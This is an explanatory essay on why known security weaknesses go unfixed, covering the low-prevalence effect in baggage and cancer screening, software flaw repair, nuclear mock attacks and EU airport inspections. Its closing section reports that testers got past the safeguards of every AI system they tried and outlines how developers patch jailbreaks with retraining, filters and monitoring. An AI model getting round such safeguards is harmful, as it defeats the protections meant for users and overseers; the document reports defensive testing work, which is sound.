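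Trained professionals make the same mistake. Radiologists missed 30 percent of a set of breast cancers during their ordinary work, but only 12 percent of the same set when half the images showed cancer, according to WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They're Rare* (2011). The researchers had picked the cases for the study, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, so 30 percent is not the hospital's overall miss rate.

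In 2013 Wolfe and other colleagues published tests of 125 newly trained TSA screeners, who searched simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when at most one bag in 20 did.

The rarity of a particular weapon may matter as well as the rarity of weapons in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a phone game about baggage screening spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognise. But if the pattern holds at airports, a screener who often finds pocketknives could still be poor at finding bombs.

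### Hasty answers

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) made the main challenge to the 2005 result in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They suspected that people often saw the rare target but had already pressed the "no" key out of habit. They gave 20 young adults a similar search for tools and let half of them press another key to reverse their previous answer.

| Experiment | Missed at 50% prevalence | At 10% | At 1–2% |
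|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 7% | 16% | 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% | 10% |

Letting people correct their answers removed most of the extra misses that occurred when targets were rare. The miss rate still rose from 4 to 10 percent, and the study was too small to rule out a real increase, with ten people who each saw only 20 rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff therefore went too far in concluding that prevalence made no difference once people could correct themselves. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) later used more complicated pictures of simulated luggage and found that people missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

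Fleck and Mitroff also told all participants to treat the task like airport security and to avoid answering "no" automatically. Participants who couldn't correct their answers still missed about as many rare tools as the volunteers in 2005, so the warning seems to have had little effect.

Hasty answers are a more plausible problem at airports than in hospitals. Fleck and Mitroff noted that screeners spend about 3 to 5 seconds on a bag, while radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. They also cited a 2003 laboratory study in which the prevalence of disease had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detected it. The later breast-cancer result suggests that haste isn't the whole explanation. Still, letting screeners run the belt backwards is an easy precaution, and it slows the queue only when a screener wants to recheck a bag.

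### Sensitivity and the threshold

Signal detection theory helps explain why a capable screener might miss a larger share of weapons when they are rare. It treats a screener's ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones as separate from how suspicious a bag must look before the screener stops it.

Suppose each bag gives the screener an impression of danger that can be written as a number. Harmless bags average 0 and bags with weapons average more, but both vary, so some harmless bags seem more dangerous than some bags with weapons. In the simplest version, each set of numbers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages is the screener's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime").

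The screener stops every bag whose number is above a threshold. A weapon below the threshold is a miss, and a harmless bag above it is a false alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The screener can reduce both only with a higher d′.

The best threshold depends on how common weapons are and how bad each mistake is. Scurich, John and Burns (2022), in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, applied the standard formula to choosing passengers for faster screening. For bags, it becomes:

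β = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (share of harmless bags / share of bags with weapons)

threshold = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

Suppose a screener has a d′ of 2 and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, whether misses or false alarms. If half the bags contain weapons, β is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the best threshold is 1. At that threshold, the screener misses about 16 percent of the weapons and stops about 16 percent of the harmless bags.

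If only 1 percent of bags contain weapons, β is 99 and the best threshold rises to about 3.3. With the same eyesight and knowledge, the screener now misses about 90 percent of the weapons and stops only about 0.05 percent of the harmless bags.

If 100 of 10,000 bags contained weapons, this screener would miss 90 of them and stop 5 harmless bags, making 95 mistakes. Keeping the old threshold would cut the misses to 16 but add about 1,570 false alarms. Someone who let every bag through would make 100 mistakes, only 5 more than this screener, who was trying to make as few as possible.

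Missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless bag. If a miss counts as much as 99 false alarms, the best threshold at 1 percent prevalence goes back to 1. But then someone has to search about one harmless bag in six. At a lane handling 150 bags an hour, with three minutes per search, that would be 72 minutes of searching every hour, more than one person could do.

Real people don't shift their thresholds as far as the error-minimising screener does. Fleck and Mitroff recorded false alarms as well as misses, which allows a rough check. For the people who couldn't make corrections, false alarms fell from 0.70 percent at 50 percent prevalence to 0.06 percent at 2 percent. Together with the miss rates, this implies that d′ was about 3.7 in both conditions and that the threshold rose by about 0.8, whereas minimising total errors would have required a rise of about 1.0. The estimate uses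 averages across ten people, and hurried key presses could produce the same numbers as a deliberate change of threshold.

People also look at fewer objects in an image when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019), a review of research on baggage X-rays. Telling screeners to be more suspicious of what they see can't help them find a weapon they never look at.

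### Making people search harder

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to force a more careful search by making people wait before answering, showing the two halves of a picture one after the other, or using an eye tracker to point out areas the searcher hasn't looked at. None of these reduced the effect. Filming people as they searched improved their detection overall, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

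Researchers did eliminate the effect with one change of instructions, asking people to pick the object that looked most like the target instead of deciding whether a target was there. At a checkpoint, this would mean picking a suspicious object in every bag. The effect came back when another team added a second step, in which people decided whether the object they had picked was a target.

Trying harder seems to reduce the low prevalence effect somewhat, although Scientific American's article argued that people have little voluntary control over it. The title of a 2025 paper states that *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), unequal rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately, though prevalence had a stronger influence than reward. An airport couldn't easily use false feedback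 for long, because screeners who discovered it might stop believing true reports as well.

### Fake threats on the X-ray screen

The best-supported remedy is to make targets less rare. In 2007 Wolfe and his colleagues tested seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only one improved the detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right. False alarms also rose, as they would if people had lowered their thresholds. The newly trained TSA screeners also did better after such a burst.

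Becker and colleagues spread the extra targets through the task instead. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 pictures, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 more pictures that all had a T, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the original Ts without noticeably raising false alarms.

The benefit depended on which targets the extra pictures contained. In another experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and when all the extra targets were Ts, they got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that the students looked at about as many objects as before but looked sooner at those resembling the more common target, which may explain this. A final experiment suggested that the benefit came from targets seeming more common, and not from the feedback alone.

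Airports already use a version of this method, called threat image projection. The X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that screeners otherwise get little feedback because real threats are rare.

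*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of whether these scores predict how well screeners find real prohibited items. It covers about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compares the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests in which people carried real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent higher odds of finding the real item.

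Screeners found 79 percent of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the projected ones. Some projected images are too easy, and Riz à Porta and colleagues found that screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Scores rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or had begun to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year.

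But the study doesn't show that projecting fake threats makes screeners better at finding real ones, because every screener saw the fakes. The fakes may also be too rare to help much. The European airport added them to 2.9 percent of bags, while in Becker's first experiment the extra pictures brought the total share with targets to 25 percent. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people missed nearly a third of the targets at 2 percent prevalence, so screeners may still miss many weapons after the rate rises from almost zero to 3 percent.

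Showing more fakes would take time, since screeners have to look at the bag again after the system removes the image. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who sees threats only as projections may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system indicates it contains no fake. They recommend frequent covert tests as well, partly to remind screeners that a threat can be real.

American results are harder to judge. TSA also projects fake threats into X-ray images, but GAO's 2016 review of screeners' performance left out their X-ray scores and covert-test results because the data were sensitive, classified or unreliable.

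### Retraining

Agencies often respond to a failed test with more training, which can improve sensitivity but may not help screeners find new weapons. Researchers at the University of Illinois trained 16 young adults to find knives in X-rayed luggage. The participants became more efficient, but the improvement didn't carry over to knives of different sizes. A course built around the item screeners missed in the last test could have the same weakness.

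Training people to recognise harmless items may be more flexible, since nobody can list every possible bomb. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* (2021), novices learned 14 categories of permitted items and then searched simulated bags. Across four experiments, they learned to search effectively this way. Because the participants were novices, it is unclear how much the training would help experienced screeners.

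RTI International, a research institute that studied TSA's screeners, advised the agency to give them more feedback on how well they search and to fit their training to individual needs. That should help screeners who don't know which weapons they tend to miss, but it won't make those weapons more common in their daily work.

### A second reader

A second screener could catch some of the weapons the first one misses. If each misses 30 percent of weapons, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9 percent. But if either can stop a bag, false alarms nearly double. Two screeners who each stop 2 percent of harmless bags would together stop almost 4 percent.

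Screeners' mistakes probably aren't independent, since some weapons are hard for everyone to see. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, a conference abstract, describes an experiment in which people saw the same pictures twice. In one set of pictures, they missed the same target both times in 12.8 percent of cases, compared with the 6.8 percent expected by chance. The people were checking their own work, so a different person might do better, but would still struggle with a well-hidden weapon.

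Trials of actual second readers have had mixed results. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which two readers reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which they didn't, and warn that the cost may be prohibitive. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. A hospital that already pays for two readers therefore has little reason to switch. An airport would have to hire more staff or reserve the second reader for bags that the first found difficult.

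### Better machines

A machine that makes weapons easier to see raises d′, so screeners can miss fewer of them without more false alarms. But screeners with a higher d′ still miss more weapons when weapons are rare. If the screener in the earlier example had a d′ of 3 and still minimised total errors, they would miss about half the weapons at 1 percent prevalence, down from 90 percent, but half is still poor for airport security. Scurich and colleagues report that common diagnostic tests, such as those for prostate cancer, usually have a d′ between 1 and 2, and rarely reach 3.

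The computed-tomography (CT) scanners that TSA's head wanted in 2017 should help, because their 3D images allow more automatic checking. *Where are you hiding the pangolins?* (2024), a review of ways to detect smuggled wildlife, notes that CT scanners usually cost more than 2D scanners and that some are slower. The review describes what the machines can do, but it isn't a trial of how many more threats working screeners find with them.

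Software can also search the image, and a long run of bags without weapons doesn't make it more likely to miss one. It has become good at finding guns and knives, which have distinctive shapes. Homemade bombs remain much harder to find, according to *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection* (2026), because they vary so much and can look like the phones and laptops that hide them.

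The software can't avoid false alarms either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it catches 90 percent of bombs and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless bags. If one bag in 100,000 contains a bomb, only about one alarm in 5,600 will be real. Staff have to search every flagged bag, and after months of false alarms they may become careless.

### From pictures to checkpoints

The low-prevalence effect is probably too weak to explain the worst covert-test results by itself. People in laboratories have missed 30 to 40 percent of rare targets, and sometimes more, but the leaked miss rate for 2015 was about 95 percent. The auditors may have hidden their items much better than the experimenters did. At the European airport, the odds of finding an item in the most complex covert tests were about an eighth of those in the simplest. Rarity and good concealment together could produce a very high miss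 rate.

Most of the testers in 2015 also went through body scanners, which often mark a spot for the officer to search by hand, so the officer doesn't have to find a weapon in a picture. Officers may search less carefully because almost every earlier alarm was false, which would resemble the low-prevalence effect. But they may also miss a weapon because they don't know how to do the pat-down, feel awkward about touching a stranger or are in a hurry. Experiments with letters and X-ray pictures can't separate these causes.

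Other failures have nothing to do with how rare the targets are. If a body scanner can't detect objects inside shoes, even a perfectly attentive officer won't find a bomb there by looking at the screen. When the metal detector went off at the veterans' hospital, the staff could have found the investigator's knife just by stopping him and looking in his bag.

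## Explanations for leaving known failures in place

The difficulty of spotting rare threats helps explain why retrained screeners still miss weapons, but not why three of the nine weaknesses that TSA's testers reported waited months before anyone took charge of them.

Researchers in several fields have tried to explain that kind of delay. An agency may not suffer the consequences of a failure, or the repair may not be worth the expense. Staff may have got used to the problem, officials may fear blame, or nobody may have the time and money to do the work. Several of these explanations can apply to the same case, but each implies something different about when repairs happen. Some of the best evidence for testing them comes from software and nuclear power, where outside pressure seems to be associated with better repair. But organisations under that pressure usually have other advantages that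 could also explain the better repair.

### Who pays for the repair

In 2001 the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as many security failures as bad technology, because the people who could protect a system often don't bear the losses when it fails. In one of his examples, American banks had to refund a disputed cash machine withdrawal unless they could show the customer was wrong. British banks could often leave the customer with the loss, so they had less reason to stop fraud.

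TSA has a similar problem at airport checkpoints. Fixing a weakness immediately takes up money and staff time and lengthens queues. If TSA leaves the weakness in place, passengers and airlines would bear most of the loss from an attack, which may never happen while the current managers are in their jobs. Until 2015, TSA made this worse by judging airport managers mainly on waiting times, so a manager who told screeners to search more carefully could expect a worse score.

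If incentives are the main problem, agencies should make repairs faster when they face consequences for delay. The airport evidence is ambiguous. Before 2001, screeners found more of the test guns than of the simulated bombs. Their airline could be fined if they missed the guns but not if they missed the bombs. However, the guns were also easier to see. Cases where regulators can shut down a plant or penalise an airport provide a better test.

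### Whether the repair is worth its cost

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, have long argued that some of the money governments spend on aviation security buys too little safety. By their reasoning, an agency can know about a weakness and be right to leave it alone. The yearly benefit of a repair is:

saving = attempted attacks per year × loss from a successful attack × fall in the chance of success

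Suppose a successful attack would cost $1 billion and anyone who tried now would succeed. A repair would halve the chance of success and cost $2 million a year. It would save an average of $0.5 million a year if someone tries once in 1,000 years, and $5 million a year if someone tries once in 100 years, so it is worth making only in the second case. The repair breaks even at one attempt every 250 years.

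A covert test helps estimate only the last term, the chance of success, and not how often anyone will try. Two officials could therefore agree fully on the 2015 airport results and still reasonably disagree about whether to make a repair.

Whether the repair is worthwhile also depends on the size of the loss and how much the repair lowers the miss rate. If the attack would cause a $10 billion loss, the repair pays for itself even at one attempt in 2,500 years. If the loss is $1 billion but the repair lowers the miss rate only from 95 to 80 percent, it saves $1.5 million a year at one attempt in 100 years, which is less than it costs. An attacker who finds one route closed may also choose another, which would reduce the saving further.

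Stewart and Mueller applied this reasoning to airport body scanners in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*. They expected the scanners to cost $1.2 billion a year by 2014. In *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) told TSA that the scanners, even if they worked, did not reduce risk by nearly enough to justify their cost. If, for example, the scanners halved the chance of success for an attack that would cost $10 billion, they would be worth the money only if someone attempted such an attack about once every four years.

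That is a serious argument against buying the scanners, but a much weaker one against fixing how officers use the ones TSA already owns. The eight-hour course that TSA gave 46,000 screeners in 2015 would cost about $15 million in staff time at an assumed $40 an hour, or a little over 1 percent of one year's spending on the machines. At that price, the fix could be worth making even if buying the scanners was a mistake.

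If agencies were deliberately accepting these risks, one would expect them to make the cheap repairs first and record why they rejected the others. The NRC came closest to this when it explained why it would not order immediate checks on licences for smaller radioactive sources. GAO disagreed with the NRC's reasons, but could dispute them because the NRC had stated them.

Most of the other agencies' records are less complete. TSA and VA often failed to record what they had decided about a recommendation, or why. Leaving some of the weaknesses unfixed may have been reasonable, but outsiders couldn't tell without those records.

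Secrecy is a poor excuse for the missing records. As Harper and colleagues pointed out, an agency can publish a cost-benefit analysis without revealing technical details or threat information. An assumed attack rate and an estimated loss wouldn't help anyone get a bomb through screening. The miss rate is more sensitive, but TSA could give a range or show how low the rate would have to be for a measure's benefits to exceed its costs.

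### Growing used to failure

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered an explanation that depends less on calculation in her 1996 book on the space shuttle *Challenger*. On earlier flights, NASA's engineers had found that hot gas was damaging rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called this growing acceptance the normalisation of deviance. The people involved mostly followed the rules and believed they had assessed the risk properly.

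Normalised deviance seems likely at airport checkpoints, because a missed dummy bomb never explodes. Before 2015, TSA's own tests had shown failures similar to those in the inspector general's tests, but they hadn't prompted a comparable overhaul. Vaughan's theory would predict this, but the same thing would happen if officials were worried and kept quiet, and test results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Vaughan could trace how NASA's standards slipped because she had its internal documents and could interview the people involved. Nobody has published a similar history of airport screening, so her explanation remains plausible there but largely untested.

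John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt plans, inspections and certificates partly because outsiders expect them, and then keep these formalities separate from daily work. If so, an organisation could do well on its routine checks but badly when someone independently tests what its staff do.

At Cologne-Bonn airport, undercover EU inspectors got six of 12 weapons or bomb parts through the X-ray checks, according to leaked results reported by The Local, a news site. The company that ran the checks said that its staff passed 98 percent of the German federal police's tests. If the screeners had had a 98 percent chance of finding each of the EU inspectors' items, they would have missed six or more out of 12 only about once in 19 million rounds. The two sets of tests must have differed greatly, perhaps because the police used easier items or the screeners recognised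 the testers.

The screeners did no better when they knew a test was coming, missing nine of 12 items, according to DW, Germany's international broadcaster. The difference between six and nine could easily be luck, but the result suggests that a lack of alertness wasn't their main problem. The company said it was surprised and immediately gave its staff more training. It may well have believed its 98 percent figure. A formal measure that no longer reflects practice is dangerous because managers who trust it have no reason to look for a problem.

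### Fear of blame

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Fixing a security weakness can attract blame because it may lengthen queues and it confirms that officials knew about the weakness. If nobody outside the agency has seen the finding, an official may be safest saying nothing.

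If this explanation is right, organizations should fix failures faster when outsiders know about them, and be more secretive when a finding reflects badly on the person who has to act on it. TSA made its big changes in 2015 after the inspector general, who reports to Congress, found failures that TSA's own testers had already found. But TSA may have trusted the inspector general's tests more than its own. The shoe-screening case may also fit, though the evidence of motive is circumstantial.

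Software allows a better test because people who find flaws routinely threaten to publish them. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's owner privately and gives them a set period, often 90 days, to fix the flaw. After that, the finder may publish the details even if the flaw remains.

The Zero Day Initiative passes flaws found by independent researchers to software companies and gives them 120 days to fix each one. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,417 of its advisories for *SoK*, a review of AI's effect on software security. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median is unlikely to have stayed just under the deadline for a decade by chance, so companies probably plan their repairs around it. Still, companies can have other reasons to fix flaws quickly. In 2026, Google's Chrome team took a median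 of 36 to 45 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders.

Governments couldn't safely apply the software practice of publishing flaws after 90 days to airports. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but TSA can't replace its scanners in 90 days, and publishing a way past them that still works could get people killed. TSA could instead publish how many serious weaknesses remain unfixed and for how long, which would put some pressure on officials without showing attackers where to look.

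### More flaws than people to fix them

Officials usually prefer a more innocent explanation, which is that they lack the staff, money or equipment to fix everything. That is sometimes true, as with the CT scanners that TSA couldn't afford in 2017. But limited capacity can't explain every delay, because appointing someone to lead a repair costs almost nothing.

If failures go unfixed because repair capacity is limited, a sudden rise in findings should slow repairs or leave more of the failures unfixed. AI produced such a rise in software in 2026. Lbath and colleagues report that publicly recorded software flaws rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Only 2,290 of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, up from 268 in all of 2025. But most records name no tool, so AI's real share is unknown and probably larger.

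Companies didn't become noticeably slower at fixing flaws that outsiders reported. The Zero Day Initiative's yearly median time to fix stayed in its usual range. The median for the most recent quarter rose to 148 days, but that was based on only 28 flaws fixed over six weeks. Chrome's median was 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI finder, shorter than for its other outside reports.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied companies whose findings rose especially sharply. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave 12 organisations, itself included, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and IBM joined them in May. The 13 firms had been disclosing about 29 flaws each per month. Compared with those of Chinese firms, which couldn't use the model, their disclosures rose by about 120 percent, or about 36 more flaws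 per firm each month.

Mosk checked whether repairs had slowed by looking at 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to these and other companies. The firms with the model became no slower than the others, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Makers of Linux, a free operating system that includes software from many companies, also continued to pass on fixes for these firms' flaws in a median of one day.

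These results are encouraging, but they cover only flaws that somebody both fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said that within a month its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, most of them still undisclosed. The 13 firms disclosed roughly 470 extra flaws a month. At that pace, disclosing 10,000 would take almost two years, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same organisations or kinds of flaw. Mosk accepts that the shortage of people to make repairs may show up among the undisclosed flaws.

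Repair times can stay steady while the backlog grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team receives 100 flaws a month and fixes them all in about 90 days. An AI model then raises the number to 300. If the team fixes only the 100 most urgent, as quickly as before, the median time for completed repairs won't change, but the backlog will grow by 200 a month. Reports from the Zero Day Initiative come with a deadline, so a busy company has good reason to put them ahead of flaws that only its own staff know about.

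The share of reports that ever lead to a fix is therefore more informative, and it varies widely. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes that report flaws in different ways.

| Programme | How it reports flaws | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz (before AI) | Through the projects' own testing | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 (before AI) | Selected reports | 376 | 93% |
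| Big Sleep | Selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Selected reports | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, 2019–2023 (before AI) | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

Outsiders who reported thousands of flaws got at most about a quarter of them fixed. The recipients often maintain free software, some as volunteers, and each report takes time to check even if it turns out to be wrong. Limited capacity is an obvious explanation for the unfixed flaws, but weak incentives would have the same effect, since a volunteer gains little from fixing a flaw that mainly endangers other people.

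The AI boom can't be the whole cause, because the same problem affected the automated tester syzbot before AI models were finding flaws. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in the software they cover and in the validity, severity and age of the flaws they report. Anthropic's figures run to November 2026, so some of its reports may have been too recent for anyone to have acted on them.

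Even a finished fix may not remove the danger. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7 percent failed to remove the flaw completely. Users also have to install the fix, and large companies can take more than six months to install it on 90 percent of their machines. The TSA faces the same problem when it rewrites a procedure, because the new rule helps only once screeners at every airport follow it.

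### Nuclear plants under mock attack

The owner of an American nuclear plant has stronger reasons than TSA to fix a security failure. The NRC, an outside regulator, can order changes, impose fines or shut the plant down. It also tests the guards with force-on-force exercises, mock attacks like the one at the Y-12 weapons plant. The attackers succeed if they disable everything in a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably seriously damage the reactor's core.

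NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* says the agency promptly reviews any significant deficiency. The plant then takes compensatory measures "when appropriate" while it works on a lasting repair. It might post extra guards until it can build a barrier. The rule requires someone to consider the danger in the meantime, though it doesn't guarantee an immediate repair. TSA had no comparable system for its stopgaps.

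The public results are much better than they were in the 1990s.

| Period | Tested | Attackers succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| By 1998 | 57 plants | At 27 plants (47%) |
| Mid-2000s to 2010 | 136 inspections, about 400 mock attacks | In 10 attacks (about 2.5%) |
| 2012 | 23 inspections | In 1 exercise |
| 2025 | 33 exercises | In 2 exercises (6%) |

The 1998 figures come from *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC. Plants had strengthened their security before those tests and still failed almost half the time. The figures up to 2010 come from the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2012), and a later edition covers 2012.

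The rows count different things, so they can only be compared roughly. If each of the ten successful attacks up to 2010 happened in a separate inspection, attackers succeeded in 7 percent of inspections, compared with 47 percent of plants in the 1990s. Easier tests probably don't explain the drop. NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* says that after September 2001 the agency made plants defend against a tougher attack and replaced improvised attack teams, which had often included the plants' own guards, with specially trained ones. The rise to 6 percent in 2025 is weak evidence of a real increase, because with only 33 exercises the true rate could be from about 1 to 20 percent.

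This is the best public evidence of improvement from any security test discussed so far, but it doesn't show that plants repair each weakness the NRC finds. The details are secret, so outsiders can't see whether the attackers got in by the same route three years later. NRC staff wrote in 2026 that the exercises reveal fewer weaknesses than they used to, but that inspectors still find deficiencies after many earlier inspections and exercises.

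The NRC also seldom needs to use its strongest powers. It judged every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 to be of very low security significance, the mildest of its four grades, even though the guards had failed to protect the plant in the simulation. The NRC need not take further action on a finding with that grade once the plant has corrected the problem. The threat of a shutdown may still encourage owners to make repairs before the NRC has to insist.

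Compulsion is only one of the differences between a nuclear plant and an airport. The NRC tests every plant every three years, compared with about every eight before 2001. The agency describes in advance the kind of attack a plant must be able to stop, so the owner knows what counts as good enough. The owner would also lose a very expensive reactor in a successful attack. Guards fighting off an armed team also don't have to find one bomb among thousands of harmless bags.

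As at Y-12, the guards know that an exercise is coming, which also lets the plant keep a second set of guards on real duty. A good result shows what the guards can do when they are ready, so the nuclear figures may look better than they would if the tests were unannounced.

The NRC's record suggests that outside pressure helps get failures fixed. The agency makes nuclear plants respond promptly to failed exercises, but for years it left a weakness in its own rules, which didn't require sellers to verify licences for smaller quantities of radioactive material. GAO could recommend a fix but couldn't order one. Because both cases involve the same agency, the contrast fits the incentive explanation. It also fits the explanation that the NRC reasonably accepted the risk, since a reactor meltdown would be far worse than a dirty bomb made with such material.

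The nuclear tests will soon become less independent. In July 2025 the industry's trade group asked the NRC to stop running the exercises and let plants run their own. The NRC granted much of that request in April 2026, according to its *Staff Requirements* (2026). Plants will have a larger part in designing the attacks, and after the current three-year cycle the NRC will watch one exercise that the plant runs itself. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* says the wider changes to security inspections keep the same basic goals while using about half the resources.

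Twenty years of better results are a fair reason to spend less on testing, but NRC staff noted that the exercises run by plants have none of the NRC's current protections against conflicts of interest. The NRC designs the attacks itself, uses an independent attack team and supplies standard equipment to record the simulated shooting. Even the current attack teams aren't completely separate from the industry, because the trade group manages one team and two plant owners manage the other, under NRC supervision.

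Airports that tested their own TSA screeners recorded higher detection rates than outside teams did. The NRC has said it will step in promptly if performance falls significantly, but TSA's experience suggests that a fall may be harder to detect if each plant helps write its own test.

### European airport inspections

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can also put pressure on an airport. If its inspectors find serious deficiencies, it can alert every member state and have flights from that airport treated as if they came from outside the EU. Transfer passengers and their bags then need extra checks when they land elsewhere. The resulting delays and lost business would give the airport and its airlines an incentive to fix the deficiencies, which most covert tests don't provide.

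Frankfurt Airport faced that threat in 2014. DW's *Major security lapses at Frankfurt Airport* (2014) describes a leaked report that undercover EU investigators had got weapons or other dangerous items through security about half the time. According to the report, X-ray staff didn't know how to read the images. The airport confirmed that it had been told to improve and said it would retrain 2,500 workers (The Local, *Security tests find holes at Frankfurt airport*, 2014).

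The response was fast, but no public retest shows whether it worked. The airport had also had a bad result in 2006, when the German federal police got test items through about a third of the time, according to DW. Screeners may have got worse over the next eight years, or the EU investigators may have run harder tests. The federal police were testing Frankfurt several times a month in 2014, but those tests had not prevented the failure.

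The European Commission can be slow to act when a government is at fault. At the end of 2012, it found problems with Germany's monitoring of airport security. Agence Europe's *Germany referral due to airport security concerns* reports that the Commission sent a formal notice in July 2014 and a further warning that November, then referred Germany to the European Court of Justice. A government could apparently fail to comply for more than two years before a judge looked at the case.

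Recent results give little sign that inspections are raising standards. Airports must correct any deficiency by a deadline, but inspectors have consistently found airports meeting about 80 percent of requirements since 2010, according to the European Commission's *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EC) N° 300/2008* (2026). Airports may still be correcting many deficiencies on time without raising that rate, because inspectors visit different airports each year and the rules keep changing. But the steady rate suggests that correcting mistakes at one airport has done little to prevent them at others.

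The Commission also does little checking of its own. It carried out 17 first inspections of airports and four follow-ups in 2024, according to the European Commission's *2024 Annual Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EC) N° 300/2008* (2026). In 2025 it carried out 12 first inspections and no follow-ups. It imposed no extra checks on any airport's flights in either year and took no government to court.

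National authorities are supposed to do most of the monitoring, but in both years the Commission's airport visits showed that this monitoring could work better in every country it inspected. The Commission has only seven full-time aviation security inspectors, helped by about 70 auditors borrowed from national governments, and aims to inspect at least 15 percent of EU airports every five years. At that minimum pace, most European airports could go decades without a Commission inspection, whereas a nuclear plant's owner knows that mock attackers will be back within three years.

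## Repeated safety tests of AI models

Nuclear plants go three years between mock attacks, but testers can run thousands of old attacks against a new AI model on the day it comes out. AI testing should therefore give better evidence of whether weaknesses get fixed than tests of airports or power plants do. The results so far suggest that some developers have made their models much harder to misuse, while others have left weaknesses that their competitors had already dealt with.

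By late 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, but the best-defended ones took its experts hours instead of minutes. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, published a comparison of models from four companies. Two models resisted every attack, and the other two took little effort to break.

### How developers repair a model

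A model learns its behaviour from training, so a developer usually can't fix a jailbreak by correcting a faulty line of code. The developer can instead retrain the model, for example to reason about its rules before it answers, or add filters, which are separate programs that check the user's request or the model's answer. Some developers also monitor the reasoning a model writes out before answering, or the activity inside the model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on FAR.AI's comparison, recommends combining several of these methods, so that one can stop an attack that gets past another.

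Other fixes don't change the model. The developer can withhold tools, such as the ability to run programs, or offer a risky service only to customers it has checked. It can also look for accounts that keep making harmful requests and ban them, which gives attackers fewer chances to fool the model.

Repairs also differ in how much they cover. Suppose a tester reports a message that gets a model to explain how to build a weapon. The developer could block that message, but a tester who rewords it might get the same answer. A filter trained on many variations of the message would stop more attacks of that kind, but perhaps not other kinds. The most ambitious repair would remove the model's tendency to give the explanation, however anyone asked for it.

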